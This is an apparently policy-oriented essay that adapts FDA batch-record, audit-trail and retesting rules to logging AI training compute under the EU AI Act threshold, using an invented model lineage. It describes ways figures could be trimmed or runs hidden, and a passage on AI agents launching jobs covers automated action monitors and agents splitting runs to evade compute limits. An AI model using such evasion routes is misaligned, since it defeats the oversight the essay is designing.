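The equivalent for training would be a scheduler that allocates chips only to jobs numbered from an unbroken series, controlled by someone outside the training team. A job that crashed after ten minutes would keep its number, with a line added to explain the crash. FDA similarly expects firms to log, investigate and justify aborted injections on laboratory instruments.

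A research group may launch thousands of jobs a week. Software can easily number them all, but somebody has to write the explanations. The developer could explain small jobs in groups, but the register should still list each one's number and hours. If jobs below, say, 1,000 GPU-hours were exempt, 400 of them could use nearly 400,000 GPU-hours, enough for a substantial piece of training, without being recorded. The jobs should also be numbered in a single series across the whole company. If each cluster has its own series, a developer can show an auditor a complete series from one cluster and leave out another cluster altogether.

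### Accounting for 7.60 million GPU-hours

The pre-training run of 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP in the invented lineage should need about 6.32 million GPU-hours at the H100's unrounded peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation. The cluster logged 7.60 million. The developer attributes some of the difference to restarts, evaluations and idle time. The last column shows how much computation the chips could have done in those hours at the same utilisation.

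| Entry | GPU-hours (million) | Possible FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Expected for the run | 6.32 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Restarts after failures | 0.45 | 6.4 × 10^23 |
| Evaluations | 0.33 | 4.7 × 10^23 |
| Idle time | 0.10 | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Unexplained | 0.40 | 5.7 × 10^23 |
| **Logged by the cluster** | **7.60** | **1.08 × 10^25** |

The unexplained 0.40 million GPU-hours are about 5% of the log, equivalent to 1,000 chips running for nearly 17 days. They correspond to 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP, almost as much as the 6 × 10^23 FLOP used by the post-training run in the same lineage. If the synthetic text were public, the declared total would be 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and an undeclared run of this size would raise the true total to about 1.02 × 10^25.

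The gap may also come from the assumed utilisation. If the chips averaged 37.6% utilisation instead of 40%, the run itself needed 6.72 million GPU-hours and the gap disappears. The training log can settle this because it records how fast the model processed its data. For a model with 10^11 parameters, 40% utilisation means about 659 tokens per second per chip, and 37.6% means about 620. The developer should therefore calculate the expected hours from measured speed. Erben and colleagues give 20–60% as the typical range of utilisation for large models, which would put the expected figure anywhere between 4.2 and 12.6 million GPU-hours, so a developer who assumed a utilisation could close almost any gap by choosing a convenient number.

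The explained hours need evidence too. The 0.45 million GPU-hours labeled "restarts" exceed the unexplained remainder, and a run could easily be hidden in them. On a cluster of 10,000 chips, they equal 45 hours of lost time, or 90 failures lasting half an hour each. If the log shows only 20 failures, the explanation is probably wrong. A reviewer would want to see job numbers and results for the hours attributed to evaluations.

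Restarts also make training compute harder to count. After a crash, the software returns to the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. The Frontier Model Forum's exclusion of discarded branches might cover the steps lost in the crash, but it is less clear whether the Commission would treat them as having contributed to the model. The run record should therefore list repeated steps separately from the time spent reloading.

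If a regulator tolerated a remainder of 2%, a developer could cross the threshold without declaring it. Of 7.60 million GPU-hours, 2% is enough for 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than the gap between a declared 9.8 × 10^24 and the threshold of 10^25. It would make more sense to set the limit in FLOP and tighten it as the declared total approaches the threshold. A regulator could also count unexplained hours as training until the developer accounts for them. That would be hard on an honest developer with poor logs, but it would give the developer a good reason to improve them.

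### A specimen run record beside the EU documents

Two existing lists show what an EU regulator might receive instead of a batch-style record. Erben and colleagues list five items that providers should keep ready for verification: the computing capacity allocated to each training phase, utilisation rates, the estimation method with its assumptions, the duration of training, and the model's architecture. The *Model Documentation Form* is a template for developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The table compares both with a specimen record for the same pre-training run. All names and dates in it are invented.

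| Field | Specimen entry | Nearest drug rule | Erben and colleagues | Code's form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run number | 2026-0417, for Model M | Lot number, § 211.130(c) | No | Model name only |
| Plan | Version 1, 24 February; version 2, 12 March (new data mix) | Copy of master record, § 211.188(a) | No | General account of training |
| Counting status | Counts in full | None | Within method and assumptions | Within method |
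| Start and end | 3 March, 06:00 UTC, to 3 April, 22:00 UTC | Dates, § 211.188(b)(1) | Duration | Days, to at least one significant figure |
| Chips | 10,000 H100s, Cluster A, machines 1–1,250 | Equipment, § 211.188(b)(2) | Cluster specifications by phase | Type of chip |
| Parent checkpoint | None; random starting values | In-process material, § 211.188(b)(3) | No | Only models already on the market |
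| Data | File list D-31 and its hash; no synthetic text | Component batches, § 211.188(b)(3) | No | Types, sources and selection methods |
| Tokens processed | 1.5 × 10^13, repeats included | Weights and measures, § 211.188(b)(4) | Not listed separately | Size of the dataset, to at least two figures |
| Parameters | 1.0 × 10^11, all active, all updated | None | Counts and activation patterns | Total, to at least two figures |
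| Number format and utilisation | 16-bit; 40%, measured, recomputation excluded | In-process results, § 211.188(b)(5) | Utilisation, measured and from scaling experiments | No separate field |
| GPU-hours | 6.32 million expected, 7.60 million logged | Yield, § 211.188(b)(7) | Only by multiplying capacity and duration | GPU-days, to at least one figure |
| Unexplained GPU-hours | 0.40 million; investigation open | Investigation, § 211.188(b)(12) | No | No |
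| Changes and interruptions | One change of data; 90 restarts | Deviations, § 211.100(b) | No | No |
| Checkpoints produced | 380, with hashes; the last is 0417-380 | None | No | Hash of the released model, where available |
| Training compute | 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, architecture-based | None | Method and assumptions | Total, to at least two figures, and method |
| People | Engineer who launched the run; colleague who checked it | § 211.188(b)(11) | No | No |

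The specimen suits pre-training better than reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, software scores them, and the scores guide the next update. A record of such a run would also need the number of tokens the model generated. Erben and colleagues report that this phase took a significant part of DeepSeek's compute, but that few developers have disclosed how they carry it out.

Their five items would let an auditor recalculate the compute used in a phase the developer declared. They would be much less useful for finding an undeclared phase, because none of them identifies individual runs or shows which checkpoint each run started from.

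The Code's form describes a finished model and has no fields for separate runs. Its entry for model dependencies covers only general-purpose models that were already on the market, so an internal checkpoint would not appear there. The generator in the invented lineage might appear in the entry for models and methods the developer used to produce synthetic data, but the form has no entry for the number of tokens rejected.

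The form accepts GPU-days to one significant figure, and this rounding removes most of the detail a reconciliation needs. The expected 6.32 million GPU-hours (about 263,000 GPU-days) and the logged 7.60 million (about 317,000) both round to 3 × 10^5 GPU-days. The form also asks for energy use, which could provide a rough check on the hours, but it lets the developer choose the method. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission had postponed work on a common method.

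The Code of Practice's *Transparency Chapter* commits signatories to control the documentation for quality and integrity and to protect it from "unintended alterations". That wording fits accidents better than fraud, such as a manager deliberately lowering a total to stay under the threshold.

It would be unfair to expect the form to work as a batch record, because it covers everything from licences to intended uses and signatories give its contents to the AI Office only on request. The Office can also demand further information, although Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* mentions only safety, security, copyright and training-data summaries as subjects of the Office's first formal requests, in late August 2026. Drug makers don't routinely send in every batch record either. They keep the records available at the plant, and inspectors ask for those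 of particular lots. The AI Office could work the same way if the form had one more field for the identifying number of each run in the compute total.

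## Recording who did what and when, and every later change

The specimen record for run 2026-0417 ends with the names of the engineer who launched the run and the colleague who checked it. Those names are weak evidence of who did what if a dozen engineers share the account that launches jobs, or if someone entered the names a month later. The drug rules on attribution and timing address both problems, and Part 11 requires a log of every later change.

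### A name for each significant step

Section 211.188(b)(11) requires a batch record to identify who performed each significant step and who directly supervised or checked it. If automated equipment performs the step, the current text in eCFR's *Batch production and control records* (1978) requires only the name of the person who checked the equipment's work.

The paragraph leaves "significant" undefined. Weighing the active substance in a tablet plant clearly qualifies. For AI training, a sensible list would cover the acts that can change a compute total: approving the plan, launching or resuming a run, extending it, starting another run from a copied checkpoint, and calculating the final figure. Nobody needs to sign for each of the software's parameter adjustments, which may number nearly a million during pre-training.

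FDA points out that when several people share a login, the login no longer identifies a unique individual, and the system does not conform to CGMP. Shared accounts are acceptable if they can only view data, but not for second-person review, because one person has to be accountable for a review.

In AI clusters, the equivalent of a shared login is the service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. A scheduler may, for instance, start every job as "train-prod", regardless of who requested it. Banning service accounts would be impractical because software has to run under some identity, but the scheduler can require a personal credential with each request and log both the service account and the person. Engineers could still share a read-only login to watch the training curves, but each would need a personal login to approve a plan or launch a run.

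FDA also considers it important for a firm to keep a list of who holds which privileges on each system. An AI developer should keep old versions of its list for training systems, because an auditor who reads a March entry in December needs to know who could use the account in March.

eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, the text of § 11.10, contains further controls that would suit a scheduler. One requires system checks, where appropriate, to enforce the permitted order of steps. A scheduler could refuse to start a run before somebody has approved its plan. Another requires written policies that hold people accountable for whatever they initiate under their electronic signatures, which becomes important once engineers lend their credentials to AI agents.

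### Writing the entry when the work happens

FDA requires drug makers to save data as the work is performed. A worker may not write a reading on a loose sheet, copy it into the notebook and throw the sheet away, because the sheet is the original record and nobody can check the copy without it.

The guidance illustrates the electronic version with chromatography, a common laboratory test of how much active substance a sample contains. The instrument pushes each injection of dissolved sample through a packed column, which delays some substances more than others. A detector then draws a peak for each substance, and the area under the peak gives the amount. The laboratory should save the data to durable storage after each injection instead of waiting for the end of the set. Otherwise, an analyst who sees a bad result on the fourth injection of twenty could abort the set and leave no record of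 that result.

Training software can meet this standard with little storage. If each update uses 16 million tokens, run 2026-0417 makes about 940,000 updates. Logging 200 bytes for each takes less than 200 MB, whereas a single checkpoint takes about 1.4 TB at 14 bytes per parameter, a typical size with the optimiser state included. The main risk is losing entries that are still in temporary memory. A program that writes out its measurements once an hour can lose up to an hour's entries in a crash, and those entries are needed as evidence for the 0.45 million GPU-hours labelled "restarts" in the earlier reconciliation.

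The scheduler's log and the training program's log of tokens, speed and saved checkpoints capture most of the record automatically, but neither shows why the run took place. Since the purpose may decide whether a run counts, the engineer should have to state it at launch. The scheduler could reject jobs without a stated purpose, although engineers would presumably then often enter something uninformative, such as "test".

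In a cluster of 1,250 machines, each machine has its own clock, so time stamps from different machines can disagree. A clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains 1.7 seconds a day, or nearly a minute over the 32 days of the run. An error of this size hardly affects a count of GPU-hours, but it can make a checkpoint appear older than the update that produced it. Operators can prevent this by synchronising all the machines with a common time server, and the run record should name that server and give times in UTC.

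Deliberate clock changes are more serious, because an engineer who can set the clock back can backdate a plan's approval to the day before the run started. The people who launch and approve runs should therefore not be able to change the clock. Reviewers could also compare its time stamps with a second set from the storage system.

### The audit-trail clause, phrase by phrase

Section 11.10(e) states its audit-trail requirements in three sentences. One column of the table contains the main phrases from the eCFR text, and the other two are interpretation.

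| Phrase | What it seems to rule out | Training counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| "secure" | Users who can edit the log or switch it off | Engineers' accounts can add entries but cannot change or delete them |
| "computer-generated" | A list of changes that staff fill in by hand | The scheduler and the storage system write the entries |
| "time-stamped" | Undated changes | Every entry carries UTC from a named time server |
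| "independently record" | Entries that depend on the operator's cooperation | A launch appears in the log even if the engineer never mentions it |
| "create, modify, or delete" | A log that covers edits but ignores deletions | New, converted and deleted checkpoints all get an entry |
| "shall not obscure previously recorded information" | Overwriting the old value | The old configuration stays next to the new one |
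| "available for agency review and copying" | A log that only the firm can open | An auditor gets a copy she can search |

FDA's definition also requires that a reader be able to reconstruct the course of events from the audit trail. Under the guidance, audit trails include changes to data and actions on the system, such as attempts to gain access or to rename or delete a file. The people who review a record should also review its audit trail.

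In the guidance's chromatography example, the audit trail should include the user's name, the date and time of the run, the integration parameters and details of any reprocessing. The firm should also document why it reprocessed the data. Integration parameters tell the software where a peak begins and ends and where its baseline lies, so an analyst can change the result without touching the sample. If tablets must contain at least 95% of the labelled dose and a test gives 94.6%, drawing the baseline slightly lower would enlarge the peak and might lift the result to 95.2%. Analysts sometimes have honest reasons to redraw a baseline. A proper audit trail keeps both results and the analyst's name, so a reviewer can ask why the baseline changed.

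A developer can do much the same by changing the utilisation figure. Suppose the developer of the invented lineage uses the hardware-based method and recalculates pre-training at 37.5% utilisation instead of 40%. The pre-training figure drops from 9.0 × 10^24 to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the lineage total from 1.04 × 10^25 to 9.8 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold. The raw training logs do not change, so an audit trail would also have to cover the script or spreadsheet that produces the total, with every earlier version and the reason for each change.

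#### Configuration changes

FDA's older computer policies suggest how to treat a change of settings during a training run. *Computerized Drug Processing; CGMP Applicability To Hardware and Software* generally regards hardware as equipment and application software as records. *Computerized Drug Processing; Source Code for Process Control Application Programs* explains that programs controlling a manufacturing process contain the instructions that a manual plant would put in its master production records, which need review and approval before use. By that reasoning, training code and its configuration file are records too, and an engineer who edits them during a run is amending the master record.

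Engineers may edit the configuration file and resume training from the last checkpoint. If the new version overwrites the old one, the log shows two launches with the same file name but not what changed between them. Saving the full configuration and a hash of the code at every launch and resumption would solve this. Version-control software such as Git keeps old versions by default, but someone with enough permissions can rewrite its history, so Git alone would not make the audit trail secure.

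#### Renamed and deleted checkpoints

If a team renames checkpoint 0417-380 to "exp-7-init", any lineage based on file names breaks, but one based on hashes still works because a hash depends only on the file's contents. If the storage system logs each deletion with the hash, the time and the account responsible, an auditor can still see that a missing checkpoint existed and which run produced it.

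Converting a checkpoint from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers is routine and leaves the model the same for most purposes, but it changes the file and therefore its hash. A single further training update also changes the hash. The system that performs the conversion should log the old and new hashes together. Without that entry, the converted file looks unrelated to any earlier model, and a developer could hide a model's origins with one harmless-looking command.

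### Separating administrators from the content

FDA advises keeping the system administrator independent of the people responsible for a record's content. This makes sense because an administrator can usually create accounts, reset clocks, turn off logging and delete files, which is enough to defeat all the controls above. An analyst with those powers over her own results could rerun a failing test, erase the first attempt and then erase the log entry showing the erasure. If someone else is the administrator, she would need that person's help to erase them.

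Part 11 does not clearly require firms to follow this advice. It describes a closed system as one where the people responsible for the content of the records control access. "People" presumably means the firm as a whole, so the regulation allows an independent administrator but does not require one.

On a training cluster, it would be safer for a group such as security or internal audit to control the compute log than for the infrastructure engineers who administer the machines to do so. The engineers would keep full rights over the machines but could only add to the log. The entries that matter are GPU-hours and utilisation, and the engineers are likely to produce those figures. Their managers may also judge them by the results, since idle chips are expensive. The more obvious division, between the engineers and the researchers who launch runs, would leave the log under the control of people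 who may have a stake in its figures.

This arrangement has to work in an emergency, such as when 10,000 chips are idle at night and the one person with the right password is asleep. A developer could give an engineer temporary access that automatically alerts the log's owners and ends after an hour. The alert should go out before access begins, or the engineer could use that access to suppress it.

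### When an AI agent launches the job

It is harder to attribute a training run to an individual when no individual started it. In a September 2026 post on measuring AI development, Anthropic said that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic also estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. The post does not appear to include the number of agents that launch training jobs.

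Agents also seem to increase the number of jobs one person is responsible for. OpenAI reported that experiments per active experimenter were higher in August 2026 than in any earlier month in its data, which goes back to January 2025. The rise correlates with wider use of its coding agent, Codex, but OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew considerably over the same period.

People cannot check every action at this scale. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August. At ten seconds each, checking a billion decisions would take more than 17,000 people working full time for a month. Anthropic instead passes every action through an automated monitor before execution, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for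 further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human.

Anthropic built the monitoring for safety, and nothing suggests that it keeps compute records. Still, a checkpoint that every action must pass before execution would be a good place to capture a launch, because the agent could not skip the entry. (Checkpoint here means a gate, and such a gate could write the agent's identity, the job number and the requested chips straight into the log.)

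FDA faced the question of a non-human "person" more than forty years ago. FDA's *Computerized Drug Processing; Identification of "Persons" on Batch Production and Control Records* (1982) says a firm can satisfy the identification rule for computer-controlled steps if it does all of the following:

1. document that the program contains adequate checks, and document how it performs;
2. validate the program that controls the steps;
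3. record specific checks of the initial step, any branching steps and the final step.

The firm must also show that the computer checks for the same conditions a human would, and does so at least as accurately. The policy quotes § 211.188(b)(11) without the clause on automated equipment that the regulation now includes. Since the regulation takes precedence over the policy, a drug maker should still name the person who checked an automated step.

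The third condition applies well to training runs. The initial step is the launch, the branching steps include returning to an earlier checkpoint or copying one to start another run, and the final step is saving the last checkpoint. A developer could require a human check at these steps and let software log everything in between.

A manufacturer can test a program that runs a blender and rely on the result, because the program follows the same instructions every time. An AI agent is harder to validate, because it may respond differently to the same request and the developer may replace the underlying model every few months. Validating the scheduler seems more promising, since it is ordinary software. The agent can request any job, but the scheduler refuses those without a run number, a stated purpose and a responsible person.

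The person responsible for a job may not have seen it. If an engineer leaves her agents running overnight and they launch 200 jobs, putting her name on all 200 shows who must answer for them, but not that anybody checked them. A record that merged responsibility with checking would be misleading. A better entry would give the agent's own identifier, its model version, the instruction it was carrying out and the engineer who gave that instruction, with a separate field, which may be empty, for a human check. If one agent starts others, each should pass on the identifier of the agent that started it.

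Limits on compute would make this manageable. The engineer might authorise her agents to use up to 5,000 GPU-hours overnight. The scheduler would enforce the total, and a person would have to approve anything larger. The limit should apply to the whole group of agents, because otherwise they could split a large run into many small ones. Agents should not be able to edit the log, for the same reason that engineers shouldn't.

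### A log the developer can still rewrite

Even with all these controls, the developer's executives can order the log's administrator to replace last year's database with one that looks better, because "independently" in § 11.10(e) means independently of the operator, not of the firm.

Cryptography can close part of this gap with the same hashes, or fingerprints, that identify data files. One widely used hash function, SHA-256, returns 64 characters for a file of any size. In a hash chain, the software calculates the fingerprint of each new log entry from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

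h_n = H(h_(n−1), entry_n)

Here H is the hash function, h_n is the fingerprint of entry n, and h_(n−1) is the fingerprint of the previous entry. Each fingerprint therefore depends on all earlier entries.

### A chain of three entries

A toy function that can be calculated by hand multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the run number and the GPU-hours in thousands, and keeps the last four digits. The chain starts from zero, so run 417, with 7,600 thousand GPU-hours, gets the fingerprint 417 + 7,600 = 8017.

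Run 502 generates the synthetic text in the invented lineage. Its 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP take about 562,000 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. The calculation is

7 × 8017 + 502 + 562 = 57,183,

which gives 7183. Run 530, the post-training run, follows in the same way.

Suppose the developer later cuts the generator's entry to 140,000 GPU-hours, as if the developer had generated only the quarter of the text it kept. In the full lineage, this change brings the total below the threshold.

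| Run | Original GPU-hours (thousand) | Original fingerprint | Altered GPU-hours (thousand) | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 417, pre-training | 7,600 | 8017 | 7,600 | 8017 |
| 502, synthetic text | 562 | 7183 | 140 | 6761 |
| 530, post-training | 421 | 1232 | 421 | 8278 |

If the developer leaves the old fingerprints in place, anyone who repeats the calculation for run 502 gets 6761 where the file has 7183. A careful developer would recalculate the later fingerprints too, which would make the altered file consistent. But if an outsider received the fingerprint 1232 when run 530 ended, they can tell that the file was changed, because it now ends in 8278. The outsider needs only that last fingerprint to detect a change to any of the three entries.

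The toy function is easy to cheat. Also changing the run number from 502 to 924 restores the fingerprint 7183, so the rest of the chain matches. Cryptographers design real hash functions so that nobody can find such a compensating change with any realistic amount of computation.

A fingerprint lodged with an outsider, called a commitment, lets a developer bind itself to a record while keeping the contents secret. But if an entry contains only a run number and a round number of GPU-hours, an outsider can hash every plausible combination until one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it. It must keep that number to prove later that the entry matches the fingerprint.

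### Signatures, time stamps and public logs

A digital signature links a file to a key. The developer signs the hash of checkpoint 0417-380 with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the private key was used to sign that exact file. The developer then can't easily disown the checkpoint. Whether the signature identifies a person depends on who can use the key. If twelve engineers can, it doesn't show which of them signed, which is the same problem as a shared login.

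A signature alone does not prove when a document was signed, because the developer can sign it today and write last year's date on it. To prevent this, an outside time-stamping service takes a hash of the record, adds the current time, and signs the two together. The stamp proves that the record existed by that time, so the developer can't produce a run plan in June and pass it off as one from February.

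The outside stamp does not prove that the entry was new. To show that, the developer can include something nobody could have known earlier, such as a random number that a public service issued that morning. The entry must then have been written after the number appeared and before the stamp. The checkpoint it describes could still be older.

A developer that deposits its fingerprints privately could keep two chains and show a different one to each regulator. An append-only public log prevents this if its users compare what they see. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one fingerprint covers the whole log. Anyone can verify that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it. An auditor needs only about 20 other fingerprints to confirm that a particular entry is in a log of a million. Web browsers already rely on such logs to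 detect improperly issued website certificates.

Even with a public log, the developer could lodge fingerprints of three versions of the generator's entry, with 562,000, 300,000 and 140,000 GPU-hours, and later reveal only the version that suits it. Nobody else could tell from the fingerprints what each version contained. To prevent this, the developer must account for every fingerprint it has lodged, including spoiled ones, as drug makers do with numbered blank forms.

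### Systems designed for training records

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a proof of concept from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, and the start-up Mithril Security. It addresses a problem specific to AI. An auditor can't simply repeat a training run and compare the files, because the same code and data can produce different parameters. AICert instead records the link between inputs and outputs during training.

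The system relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most servers. At startup, the system hashes the machine's firmware and critical files to reveal whether the machine has been modified. The TPM then signs a certificate linking the training code and data to the resulting parameters. A verifier who has the data can hash it and check the result against the certificate.

Aguirre and Millet call the certificate unforgeable, but they acknowledge that nobody outside the project had audited AICert and that its robustness was untested. AICert worked only for fine-tuning on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with data publicly available online. A certificate for one run would also give little information about how much compute went into the starting checkpoint, unless that checkpoint had its own certificate. The designers warned that developers would have reasons to under-report how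 much training went into a model.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, goes much further. Its system is meant for agreements between rival states. Devices on the data centre's network would capture evidence of each piece of work. The developer would keep the evidence, and the verifier would receive only signed hashes. Later, the verifier could pick random samples for the developer to open in a sealed environment, which would release only an answer in an agreed format. Such an agreement might also require developers to commit every checkpoint, with its intermediate training data, to at least one independent body.

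The designs differ in how much they rely on hardware. AICert depends on the TPM, while Cankaya's design does not use hardware signing keys as the only defence, because a government might compromise the chips before delivery. An EU regulator checking a company probably doesn't need protection against that, so a simpler system could be enough. In either case, as Cankaya warns, a hash mismatch doesn't reveal its cause, which could be cheating, a faulty memory chip or a software bug. The developer and the regulator would need to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch, much as drug makers follow written procedures when a test fails.

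Aguirre and Millet give no measured overhead for AICert, such as how much it slows training. Cankaya expects that political and commercial acceptance would require a cost below 10% of the monitored hardware's, and ideally below 1%, but these are design targets, not measurements.

Hashing the checkpoints would take little time. The 380 checkpoints of run 2026-0417 come to about 530 TB at 1.4 TB each. If each of the 1,250 machines hashes its own share at 1 GB per second, one checkpoint takes a little over a second and all of them take about seven minutes. Even if the chips stand idle during hashing, that is less than 0.02% of the run's 760 hours. The main expense would be access controls, staff and, for Cankaya's system, devices and guards at the data centre.

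A hash proves that a record has not changed since its owner lodged it, but not that the record was true. If the developer enters a false figure of 140,000 GPU-hours for the generator on the day the run ends, the chain protects that figure as well as it would a correct one.

Lodging records early makes some of them harder to falsify, because a developer that has to commit to each run as it ends can't wait for the final total and then trim whichever entry is easiest. This helps most when the developer didn't plan the whole lineage in advance. A developer that planned all 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP from the start knows which figure to falsify before it lodges anything. Network devices like those in Cankaya's design would make a false entry harder, because the evidence would come from the machines rather than the developer's account. They would still miss a run on a cluster without them, and every fingerprint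 in the log would still match.

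## Reviewing the record and accounting for failed and discarded runs

Somebody still has to read the entries in a secure log and judge whether they make sense. In a drug company this is the quality unit's job. eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* gives the unit authority to approve or reject every component, label and finished product, and to review production records for errors. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 211.192 Production record review* (2019) requires the unit to review and approve all production and control records before the company releases the batch, and the records must include any investigation into a discrepancy.

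Reviewers should also check the audit trail, which FDA compares to the cross-outs on a paper page, as often as they check the data it belongs to. For a batch record, that means after each significant step and again before release. Where the regulations set no frequency, the firm chooses one based on how critical the data are and what other controls protect them. *New Guidance Refines FDA's Thinking on Data Integrity* (Burgess, Carroll and Mann, 2018) notes that FDA's 2016 draft asked only for a review before final approval.

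A reviewer of training run 2026-0417 would want to see the changes to the plan, the 90 restarts, any copied or converted checkpoints, and each version of the compute calculation, but does not need to read all 940,000 log entries for parameter updates. Reviewing these records only at release would be too late under the EU rules. The two weeks for notifying the Commission start, at the latest, when the invented lineage crosses the threshold during post-training. If a month of safety testing follows, the deadline will pass before release.

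### When a test gives the wrong answer

Suppose a tablet must contain 90% to 110% of the labelled dose and a test gives 89.5%. Under FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), the analyst should keep the solutions and tell a supervisor, and together they should look for a laboratory error, such as a wrong dilution or a faulty instrument. If they find none, the quality unit should lead a wider investigation that includes production. Analysts may retest the original sample, but only up to a number of times the firm set in advance.

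The laboratory may invalidate the first result only if somebody observed and documented an event that could reasonably have caused it. The retest result then replaces it, but the original stays in the file with the explanation. If the investigation neither finds a cause nor confirms the first result, the quality unit must still give that result full weight when deciding on the batch.

In FDA's example, a first result of 89.5% is followed by seven retests between 98.8% and 99.1%, and nothing in production looks unusual. The quality unit might reasonably release that batch. But if a first result of 89% is followed by retests of 90% and 91%, the retests tend to confirm that the tablets are weak, even though the average of 90% is within the limits.

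"Testing into compliance" means repeating a test until it gives a passing result and then disregarding the failures without scientific justification. It works because measurements vary. If a batch is so weak that a single test has only a 30% chance of passing, an analyst who runs five tests and reports the best one has a

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

chance of a pass.

Some laboratories have disguised unofficial tests of real samples as instrument checks. Before a chromatography test, an analyst injects a standard solution several times to confirm that the instrument gives repeatable readings. An analyst who injects the real sample instead, and labels it a trial, learns whether the batch will fail before the official test begins. She can then prepare another sample and leave the first reading out of the file. FDA treats this as a violation. If a laboratory uses an actual sample for the check, that sample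 should be a properly characterised standard from a batch other than the one being tested.

A developer could do something similar with estimates of training compute. It has a choice of two estimation methods, more than one way to average them, and several defensible utilisation figures. If it tries enough combinations, one will probably put a model near the threshold below it. FDA's remedy seems to transfer well. The run plan would fix the method before training, and the file would keep every estimate, with a reason for each one rejected.

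### United States v. Barr Laboratories

The main legal precedent on retesting is *United States v. Barr Laboratories*, which the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey decided in February 1993. Barr made generic drugs at two sites. FDA inspectors criticised its testing in 1989, 1991 and 1992, and the government then asked the court to suspend or recall many of Barr's products. Judge Alfred Wolin accepted neither side's view of a failing result.

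The government argued that a single out-of-specification result should fail a batch unless the firm could invalidate it. Wolin thought this extreme. When a laboratory investigation of a failed chemical test was inconclusive, Barr had two more analysts retest the sample. If both retests passed and the average of the three results did too, it released the batch. Wolin also rejected this procedure. He left the number of retests to scientific judgement, but required firms to decide in advance when testing would stop. He suggested that five passes out of six would not be enough to overcome a failure, but that seven out of eight might be. That ratio came from an FDA inspector's testimony, and it matches the example in FDA's 2022 guidance.

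Barr tested ten tablets from a batch of aspirin with codeine, and one gave a codeine result of 64.8, below the minimum of 75 that the standard allowed for any tablet. Barr then tested fifty more, all of which passed, and released the batch. Wolin ordered a recall because Barr had no reason to think the first ten tablets were unrepresentative. He also stopped distribution of 24 products until Barr showed that its manufacturing processes were reliable.

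FDA wrote parts of the ruling into its guide for inspecting quality control laboratories, according to Pink Sheet's *QUALITY CONTROL LAB DATA MUST BE RETAINED BY PHARMACEUTICAL FIRMS*. Pink Sheet also reported that a later consent order required Barr to report out-of-specification results to FDA, except those it could clearly document as laboratory error. An article in BioPharm International calls the judge's conclusions "peculiar" and argues that they and FDA's response turned a minor quality control problem into a major one.

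That criticism concerns the statistics of retesting, but a less famous part of the opinion is more useful for training records. Barr had tried to show that its processes were reliable by studying past batches, and the government complained that Barr had left out the failures. Wolin held that a firm may exclude a test result only if a proper investigation traces it to an analyst's or operator's error. If the only reason to doubt a result is that later tests passed, it has to stay in. For whole batches, he made inclusion the default and required the firm to explain and document any gap in the chronological series. He found Barr's current selection of batches acceptable, but still ordered Barr to note the gaps and give reasons for them.

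### A register of every run

Developers also leave out some runs when they calculate total compute, so Wolin's default could apply to them almost unchanged. Their motive is different, though. While a drug analyst is tempted to hide a failure by calling it a trial, a developer near the threshold gains by hiding a successful run that contributed to the model, most easily by calling it a failure or an experiment.

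The register would therefore list every run and give a reason for each one excluded from the count. The table shows what those reasons might contain. Its second column applies the Commission's guidelines as described earlier, and the rest is extrapolated from the drug rules.

| Kind of run | Does it count? | Reason to record | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run that crashed and resumed | Yes, though the status of repeated steps is unclear | Cause of the crash and number of steps repeated | Hardware alerts and the time of the last checkpoint |
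| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Yes for the steps kept; unclear for those abandoned | Why the team went back, and how far | Whether the training curve shows the problem |
| Abandoned branch | Probably not, if it yielded only lessons | Why the team stopped | Whether any later job loaded its checkpoints |
| Research experiment | No, if it yielded only lessons | The question it was meant to answer, written before launch | Notes or decisions that used the answer |
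| Diagnostic evaluation | No | The model and the test | Whether the job changed any parameters |

The unclear items can be large. Run 2026-0417 saved 380 checkpoints over 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. If the team went back ten checkpoints and resumed training, it would abandon about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than the gap between a declared total of 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the threshold. The developer should state how much compute it abandoned and whether its declared total includes that compute.

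Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose a similar report for regulators, itemised and auditable, with a justification for every estimate and exemption. They would also count much more than the Commission does. Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best, so they regard the rejected versions as part of its development, though they accept that basic research is a grey area. With a complete register, a regulator could calculate the total under either rule.

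A list of exemptions contains only the runs that somebody thought to exempt. Generating the register from the scheduler's unbroken series of job numbers would be safer, because each run would appear in it before anyone had decided whether it counts.

Reviewers could then sample the exclusions. Suppose a developer excludes 600 runs and gives a wrong reason for 10% of them. A random sample of 30 will include at least one of them about 96% of the time. But if only one of the 600 has a wrong reason, the same sample will include it just 5% of the time, and one large run is enough to cross the threshold. Reviewers should therefore check every excluded run that is large or whose checkpoints another job loaded, and sample only the rest. None of these checks can cover a run that is missing from the register.

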